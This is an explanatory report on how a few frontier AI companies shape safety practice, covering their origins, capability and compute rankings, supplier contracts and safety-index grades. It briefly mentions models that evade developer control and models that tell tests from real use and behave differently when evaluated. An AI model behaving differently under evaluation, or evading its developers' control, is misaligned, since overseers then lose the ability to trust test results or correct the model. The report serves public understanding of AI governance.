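# How the concentration of frontier AI research in a few companies shapes safety practice

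## What are frontier AI developers, and what counts as safety practice?

Frontier AI developers are the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating software, whereas older AI programs mostly did one job each. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Only a handful of companies work at this level, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people in the field often call them "labs". Their models can also do damage, by helping someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, or by acting against the wishes of the people who run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to guide, describes most risk management in the industry as voluntary,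 though a few governments have begun to turn parts of it into law.

The word "frontier" has a relative sense and a legal one. In the relative sense, a frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at a given time, so it stops being one when better models overtake it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which became law in September 2025, instead sets a fixed threshold. According to the law firm Orrick (*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025), a model qualifies if it has general output, can adapt to a wide range of tasks, and was trained on a broad set of data using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting any later fine-tuning. Another firm, Nelson Mullins, explains in *California SB 53* that a frontier developer is anyone who trains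 or starts to train such a model. A fixed threshold is useful because operations are easier to count than capability is to measure, but an outdated model stays "frontier" in law permanently, and an unusually efficient developer might reach the real frontier with less computation.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers build these models in stages, and at each stage they can take or skip precautions. They first collect text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and may remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples while the training program adjusts its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model further, partly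 by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs the developer wants and penalises those it doesn't. At this stage, the developer decides how much effort to put into the model's conduct and how much into skills such as mathematics and coding. The company's own staff then use the model. The developer may test for dangerous abilities before or after this internal use, or not at all. It can then hold the model back, release it to a small group of customers, or open it to everyone. After release, it can monitor for abuse and correct faults.

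Most of the leading companies keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Developers can add filters to a model or withdraw it after release if they have kept the weights, but they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) that open models are very good for science but harder to control. His company sells access to closed models, which gives him an interest in making this point, but the technical difference is real.

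Internal use gets less attention than release. SB 53 requires certain developers to post a public report before they make a new frontier model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then, a company's own staff may have been using the model for some time, so a developer that waits until just before release to test it has already accepted any risk from using it internally.

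### The parts of safety practice

Safety practice is what a developer does to limit harm from its models, as opposed to what it announces. The harms at issue are mostly severe. For example, SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk", as summarized by the law firm Goodwin (2025), as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The scenarios include a model that helps create biological or chemical weapons, one that carries out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades its developer's control.

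Dangerous-capability tests are the natural place to begin, because a developer needs to know what its model can do to judge which precautions it needs. A tester might give the model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Such tests change decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. But models have become better at telling a test from real use and may behave differently in the two, so a reassuring result is now weaker evidence.

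Alignment means making a model pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is watching. One method is Anthropic's constitutional AI, which Amodei explained in the same interview with Fortune. The developer writes a set of principles and has the model answer a question. A second copy of the model checks the answer against the principles, and training then pushes the model towards answers that comply. The usual method at the time was to have large numbers of people rate answers and train the model to produce what they preferred. Amodei complained that nobody could then point to the rule behind a given answer.

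Misuse safeguards deal with what users do rather than with the model's own aims. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent and closing the account of a customer found to be running a fraud. Neither helps if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter or an account. Protecting the weights means applying ordinary computer security to an extremely valuable file, for example by allowing only a few named employees to copy it.

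In the practices described so far, the developer checks its own work. External testing brings in an outside group, typically a government institute or specialist organisation that spends days or weeks trying to make an unreleased model misbehave. Bengio and colleagues note that outside teams often have limited access but can find things that internal teams miss. They also warn that failing to find a danger does not show that the danger is small, especially when the testers had little time or access. A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with continuing, employee-like access to the company. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

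Developers usually publish some of their results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, its safety features and how it performed in tests. Anthropic published one in 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. System cards give outside readers useful information, but less than an audit would, because the company chooses what to measure and publish.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required precautions. Under a typical clause, if tests show that a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until certain safeguards are in place. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. At present the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism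 for anyone else to validate that judgement before release.

The remaining question is who inside the company can stop a release. In an early example, Sam Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk on 20 November 2015 that the bylaws of the planned OpenAI would require the board's consent before anyone released technology "that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal fight with Musk. The board was to consist of Altman, Musk, two outsiders and the man who became OpenAI's research director, so at least one member would also be building the technology. Such a rule works only if the board is willing to use it and can find out what the staff have built.

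### How the companies descend from one another

The leading labs have closely related origins, and most began with a quarrel about who could be trusted. Demis Hassabis and others founded DeepMind, the first of these labs, in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Elon Musk had been an early investor, according to *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023).

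By 2015 Altman and Musk were discussing a rival to Google. On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If so, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence that the two men's lawsuit brought to light. Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI grew out of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

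OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI argued in its founding text that human-level AI might arrive unexpectedly, and that the world would then need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest" (OpenAI, 2015). Freedom from financial obligations was supposed to make this possible. That day, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced a press release calling for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase from OpenAI's website. The version now on the site lacks the word "safely".

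OpenAI competed with Google and DeepMind from the start. Musk and Hassabis both courted the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who chose OpenAI over Google (Fortune, 2023), and Altman warned that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. By early 2017 the founders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power. Musk left the board in 2018 after a struggle over control, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company inside the non-profit.

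Anthropic split off from OpenAI in 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy; at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, and the company raised $124 million in its first large funding round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Amodei told Fortune that the group held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. One was that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers gave them more computing power. The other was that computing power alone would not give a model its values, so developers also had to do alignment or safety work. The first belief worried the founders, but it also gave them a reason to build larger models themselves.

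xAI, the most recent of the four, repeated the pattern with Musk on the other side. In March 2023 he signed a public call for a six-month pause on some AI development, and in July he launched the company. Most of its first twelve staff had worked at Google or DeepMind. One who came from OpenAI, Kyle Kosic, told Fortune (2023) that he thought monopolisation was the biggest danger of AI. Business Standard reported Musk's theory of safety, which was that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence. He didn't suggest a way to test the idea in those remarks. xAI has since become part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

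Altman's email is some evidence that these stated motives were sincere, because it was private and predates any lawsuit, but he was also writing to a rich man known to fear AI whose support he wanted. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer argued that what Musk really cared about was "Elon Musk being at the top", as Michigan Public (2026) reported, while Musk accused Altman of stealing a charity. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The founders may still have been sincere about safety, since people can fear a technology and also want to be in charge of it, and can even use the fear to argue that they should be. It is clear, however, that distrust of the existing labs led to the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in turn, and that each added a competitor.

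### Does a small field help or hurt?

There is a good case that having few developers makes caution easier. Only a few people have to agree on a limit, each company can watch what the others do, and a government can regulate them without touching the rest of the industry. California took that course with SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law's definitions target a select set of developers of the most resource-intensive models. Another argument is what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one developer's good practice pushes rivals to match it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

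The opposing view is that rivalry among a few companies makes caution harder, especially as the prize grows. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the court in the Musk trial that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead, ABC News reported. A company that believes this will see a month of testing as time lost to its rivals. The result may be a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts precautions for fear of falling behind. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure in this direction is "very real". He also admits to a tension in his own strategy, because a company is best able to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field.

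These expectations lead to different predictions. If having few developers helps safety, then when one company adopts a precaution, the others should adopt it too, and they should keep it even when it loses them customers or slows them down. If rivalry is the stronger force, companies should weaken their promises as competition grows, including the company that worries most about safety.

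## Which organisations lead frontier AI research, and why are there so few?

On the main combined measures of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the most capable AI models. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies trail them by a margin that depends on the measure. First place went from Anthropic to Google and back within about three weeks that autumn, with OpenAI close behind. Few other companies can compete, mainly because the computing power needed to stay at the frontier costs billions of dollars a year.

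### Rankings by capability

No single test covers everything a general-purpose model can do, so analysts combine several. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, uses nine tests in its Intelligence Index and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In one of the coding tests, the model changes a real software project and scores only if the project's maintainer would accept the change.

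When Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. Google took the lead a day later with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic regained it in mid-November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then came second, five points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

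These gaps are smaller than they look. Users can choose how much computation a model uses for each answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62.

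Ordinary users rank the companies differently. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, ranks Google first to third for the last week of November, Meta fourth and Anthropic fifth to tenth, with no OpenAI model in the top ten. In the separate vote on website design and coding, Anthropic took the first three places and OpenAI took four of the top ten. The best Chinese model in the general ranking, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd, but only 39 points below the winner. By the usual formula for such scores, voters would prefer the winner to Kimi K3 about 56% of the time.

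The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 7 points corresponds to roughly six months. The table applies this conversion to a leading model from each developer as of June 2026 and adds newer scores from the Intelligence Index where they exist.

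| Developer | Model, to June 2026 | ECI | Months behind GPT-5.5 Pro | Intelligence Index, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | under 1 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 | 50 (Muse Wonder) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 | – |
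| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 | 32 (GLM-5.3) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 | – |

The figures in months are rough. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro (158 to 170) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (153 to 163) overlap. Google has also closed most of its gap since June. Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points higher than Google's previous large model on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google back among the top three labs after more than seven months without a new model of that class.

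Meta has not closed the gap in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) puts Meta's Muse Wonder nine points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. But Muse Wonder, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat Gemini 4 Carbon in one of Artificial Analysis's tests of office work, so a follower can still win on particular tasks.

Epoch AI found that every model to top the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Mistral, the best-known French developer, has therefore not led the index in that time, and it has no model in the top ten of either Arena ranking.

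### Rankings by computing power and money

Ranking developers by computing power gives a different order. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That is seven or eight times its estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later. Yet GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI and Grok 4 scored 147.1. Epoch marks both estimates as speculative, but even if each were wrong by a factor of two, xAI would have used more computing power to make the weaker model. If the estimates are right, Grok 4 passes SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, while the stronger GPT-5 does not.

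OpenAI had much higher revenue than Anthropic in 2025. It took in $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, while Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion. Anthropic has grown very quickly since. Press reports cited in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its revenue for July to September 2026 at $16.8 billion, more than OpenAI earned in all of 2025. Google and Meta are harder to compare this way because they can pay for AI research out of much larger advertising businesses.

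Spending plans are even harder to compare. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to data centres through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune. OpenAI's best-known plan, Stargate, is for $500 billion, but OpenAI expects to share that cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Neither figure is the amount a company will spend on training next year. Counts of research staff are also hard to compare, since each company decides whom to call a researcher.

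### How concentrated is the field?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring makes large companies count for more. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score.

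This measure can be applied to the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, though the sample is small. On 27 October, Anthropic's models had the best score in four tests, OpenAI's in two, and Google's, Meta's and Moonshot's in one each. That gives Anthropic a share of 44.4%, OpenAI 22.2%, and each of the other three 11.1%. The squares of these percentages add up to about 2,840, equivalent to three and a half companies with equal shares.

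A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in four of the tests. Anthropic now led in two, and OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot in one each. The leader had changed, but the concentration index was still 2,840 because it depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on who holds them.

This is a crude use of the index. A close second place counts for nothing, and with only nine tests, a change of leader on one of them can move the result by hundreds of points. It also treats winning a test like winning customers. The index is more usually based on sales, but the result then depends heavily on which companies are included. The 2025 revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic alone give about 6,150, which overstates concentration because it leaves out Google, Meta and every Chinese developer.

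Even when only a few companies compete, the lead can change hands often. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for nearly as long since. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Epoch's data that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. Companies typically lead for longer than that, because a company's new model sometimes overtakes its own previous one, as OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini in December 2024.

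The leading companies have changed less than their ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each held the ECI record by the spring of 2025, and they made the three highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index in November 2026. Google's return after a poor stretch suggests that a company with enough money and computing power can fall behind for months and recover. A newcomer has to acquire both before it can compete.

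### Why so few companies reach the frontier

*Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, examines why so few companies develop frontier AI. Korinek summarises it in *Neural Network Effects*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Their argument begins with fixed costs. A developer pays for training before it has sold anything, and the cost is the same however many users the model attracts. In late 2024, pre-training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model is cheap by comparison, so a company with many customers can spread the cost of training over them and a small company cannot.

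Anthropic's accounts show how large these costs have become. In October 2026 the company published its prospectus, the document a business must issue before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and kept 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers, marketing and partners' fees. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of its computing bill went on training, research and internal use. A newcomer with the same margin would need about $9 billion in sales every six months to afford as much research computing, excluding researchers' pay.

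The same arithmetic limits how many companies can survive. Suppose that *n* equal companies share total sales of *S*, keep a fraction *m* of them after the costs of serving and selling, and must each spend *F* on research computing. They can all cover that spending only if

*n* ≤ *mS* / *F*.

With Anthropic's figures, *m* is 0.66 and *F* is about $12 billion a year. If total sales were $100 billion, there would be room for five companies. If *F* doubled and sales didn't grow, there would be room for two. Investors can keep more companies operating for some years by funding their losses. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, far more than its revenue, and continued to operate because others funded it. A new company would have to persuade investors to accept similar losses without OpenAI's customers or track record.

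Chips and electricity are scarce as well as expensive. Korinek and Vipra calculate that developers increased the computation used for frontier models 4.1-fold each year for 15 years. Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It lists chip shortages and slow permits for power connections among its risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A well-funded newcomer would still have to wait behind companies whose contracts run into the 2030s.

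Korinek and Vipra describe the shortage of researchers as another bottleneck, because few people know how to build these systems and companies bid against each other to hire them. The shortage helps rich incumbents, but it also makes them vulnerable, since employees take their knowledge when they leave. Anthropic's founders could compete with OpenAI within a few years because they had worked there.

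A successful model then brings in money to develop the next one. Anthropic earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It uses most of its computing for research and internal use. Korinek and Vipra add that a better model attracts more users, whose data can improve its successor. Users also tend to stay with a system they know. Each of these advantages is modest, but all favour companies that already have a good model.

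The last cause could matter more than the others. If AI systems speed up AI research, the company with the best system can build the next one faster and extend its lead. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting the loop at the centre of the company's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. There was little sign of a runaway leader up to mid-2026. A strong loop should keep one company on top for longer, but the lead kept changing. The loop may have been weak so far only because AI systems were doing too little of the research.

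In October 2024, Korinek counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. That count overstated how many companies were at the frontier, since GPT-4 was already a year and a half old. He also described a price war in which some observers thought the leading labs barely covered the cost of running their models. The price war has since eased for at least one company. After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. Such a margin is hard to reconcile with competition that holds prices down to running costs. It fits the economists' warning about concentration better, although the market has so far settled on a few strong companies rather than one.

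### What lets followers keep up

Building a model as good as last year's best is much cheaper than building this year's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on the ECI, almost the same as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computation. Companies that follow benefit from better chips and published methods, and they don't have to pay for experiments that failed elsewhere.

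Prices fall quickly for customers too. GPT-6.2 Sol matches the September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) for V4.1 Flash, and Anthropic charges $8 for Claude Fable 5.2. Cheap models help new companies build products on AI, but they don't help a company that wants to train frontier models, because it must recover a large investment while its rivals cut their prices.

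Distillation is a more direct way to catch up. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model gains some of the stronger model's skill without the developer having to repeat all the work behind it. The method requires access to a stronger model, so by itself it is better suited to following than to leading. The stronger model's developer can also slow distillation by restricting access. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first, and such a release, whatever its purpose, gives outsiders fewer answers to copy.

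Open-weight models help followers most, because a company can build on one without paying for pre-training. Epoch estimated in 2026 that these models were about four months behind the frontier, though individual models can be further behind. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 on the ECI in June 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier.

The Intelligence Index shows a much wider gap. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new version in October, the change in tests widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Even 12 points understates the gap, because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best model that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. The new version has harder tasks, and for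 the first time most of it consists of tests with private questions or answers. Followers may have done better on the old tests partly because developers could prepare for public questions. If so, estimates that rely on public tests make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

### How rivals depend on one another for computing power

The leading developers compete for customers, but several also buy computing power from each other. Anthropic's prospectus describes these arrangements in the most detail. The table shows the company's largest contract with each of five suppliers, using figures Tom's Hardware took from the prospectus.

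| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX, xAI's parent | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
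| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

Anthropic also expects to pay Google and others between $125 billion and $150 billion for more of Google's AI chips (TPUs). Published totals for all its contracts vary widely. Reuters reported $518 billion from a draft in September, Tom's Hardware calculated $782–807 billion in October, and the latest version of the prospectus gives the $895.4 billion mentioned above. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that such totals aren't interchangeable, because some include optional spending and others don't.

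Four of these five suppliers also compete with Anthropic. Google and xAI train their own frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft make or sell rival ones. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Amazon has invested about $18 billion. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and could favour their own models.

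Suppliers have good reasons to help a competitor. Google earns money when Claude succeeds, even if Claude takes customers from Gemini. Microsoft, long OpenAI's main partner, now profits from Anthropic as well. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes that this strengthens Microsoft's position whichever developer pulls ahead. OpenAI also depends on Microsoft, which received close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025.

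The contract with Elon Musk's SpaceX leaves Anthropic most exposed to a direct rival. At full delivery, it costs about $3.1 billion a month. At that rate, payments would have taken more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then withdraw a large amount of computing power from Anthropic within a few months, although it would lose one of its biggest customers.

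Anthropic is trying to reduce its reliance on competitors through a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and electricity and Anthropic leases the chips itself. This replaces some of its dependence on cloud companies with dependence on chip suppliers and lenders. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, has guaranteed part of one $63 billion leasing deal and could owe about $43 billion if Anthropic failed to pay. The chips Anthropic leases from Broadcom are TPUs, so it would still rely on a competitor's technology.

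The safety choices open to a developer therefore depend partly on its suppliers. In principle, a handful of companies could require precautions as a condition of supplying computing power. The contracts also make it more expensive for a developer to slow down. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon their minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, so it would save very little money by pausing training and leaving those computers idle.

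## How much do safety practices differ between developers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show far more evidence of safety work than most other developers, and those three differ much less from one another. This comparison relies mainly on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also campaigns for AI regulation, so its grades need checking against the evidence behind them.

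### The grades

Seven researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition. The institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find faults in its models. It gathered the evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies.

The reviewers graded each company in six domains. "Current harms" covers results on safety tests, reported incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. "Governance" covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. A B counted as 3, a C as 2 and a D as 1.

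| Company | Overall (score) | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
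| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades make some small differences look larger because the institute rounds scores down. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The full report gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence, but the C in the table matches the grading scale.

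Anthropic and OpenAI share the best grade for existential safety, a D+. The Future of Life Institute writes in its two-page summary and on its website that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but makes the best result sound better than it was. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies, which scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

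### What changed since the previous edition

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the institute's Winter 2025 edition and described a growing divide between the same three leaders and five other companies. Fortune (2025) reported that every company already had a D or an F for existential safety. The leaders have kept their places since then, but the order below them has changed.

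Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework and running more internal and external tests on its new model Muse Spark. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers criticised its thin testing and the reported use of its Grok models to produce sexual images of children and to "nudify" people in photographs. xAI also didn't answer the survey, though it had answered the previous edition's. Part of its fall may be due to two indicators on current harms that the institute added, one of them about serious incidents. The other 35 indicators stayed the same.

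OpenAI and Z.ai each slipped by one step and DeepSeek by two. Mistral entered the index for the first time and came last.

### What companies test before release

The evidence the reviewers received is more informative than the grades. It covers five kinds of danger: help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, the ability to automate AI research, misalignment (including deception) and manipulation of people. The table shows how many of these each company covered in published tests of one leading model.

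| Company and model | Dangers tested, of five | Outside testers named | Published instructions for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | UK AI Security Institute | System prompts and intended behaviour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 4 (not manipulation) | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Intended behaviour |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | None |
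| Meta, Muse Spark | 4 (not manipulation) | Eight firms, including Apollo Research and Irregular | None |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 4 (not AI research) | None | Some system prompts |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 0 | None | None |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | 0 | None | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | 0 | None | None |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 0 | None | None |

A system prompt is the standing text a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Publishing it lets outsiders see some of the rules the model works under.

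Developers' safety tests differ in depth, even when they cover a similar number of dangers, as OpenAI's and xAI's do. In biology, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to find faults in 52 laboratory procedures and compared its answers with those of 12 people with doctorates. It also tested the model on protein and DNA design. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists probe Claude Opus 4.7, partly using a version trained without the usual refusals. xAI mostly used existing question sets and compared Grok's scores with those of other models.

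The companies also drew different conclusions about the same danger. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's biological capability "High". Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its model would help people make known weapons, so it required stronger protections. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Google judged that the instructions Gemini gave were still too incomplete to cross its threshold, and xAI assigned no risk level. Each company sets its own thresholds, so these conclusions don't show which model was the most dangerous.

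No company reported a human uplift trial, an important kind of test, for the models in the table. In these trials, some people attempt a difficult task with the model and others without it, so researchers can measure how much the model helps. Anthropic had run trials with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and Panoplia Laboratories had tested whether several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with real laboratory work.

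### How much outsiders can check

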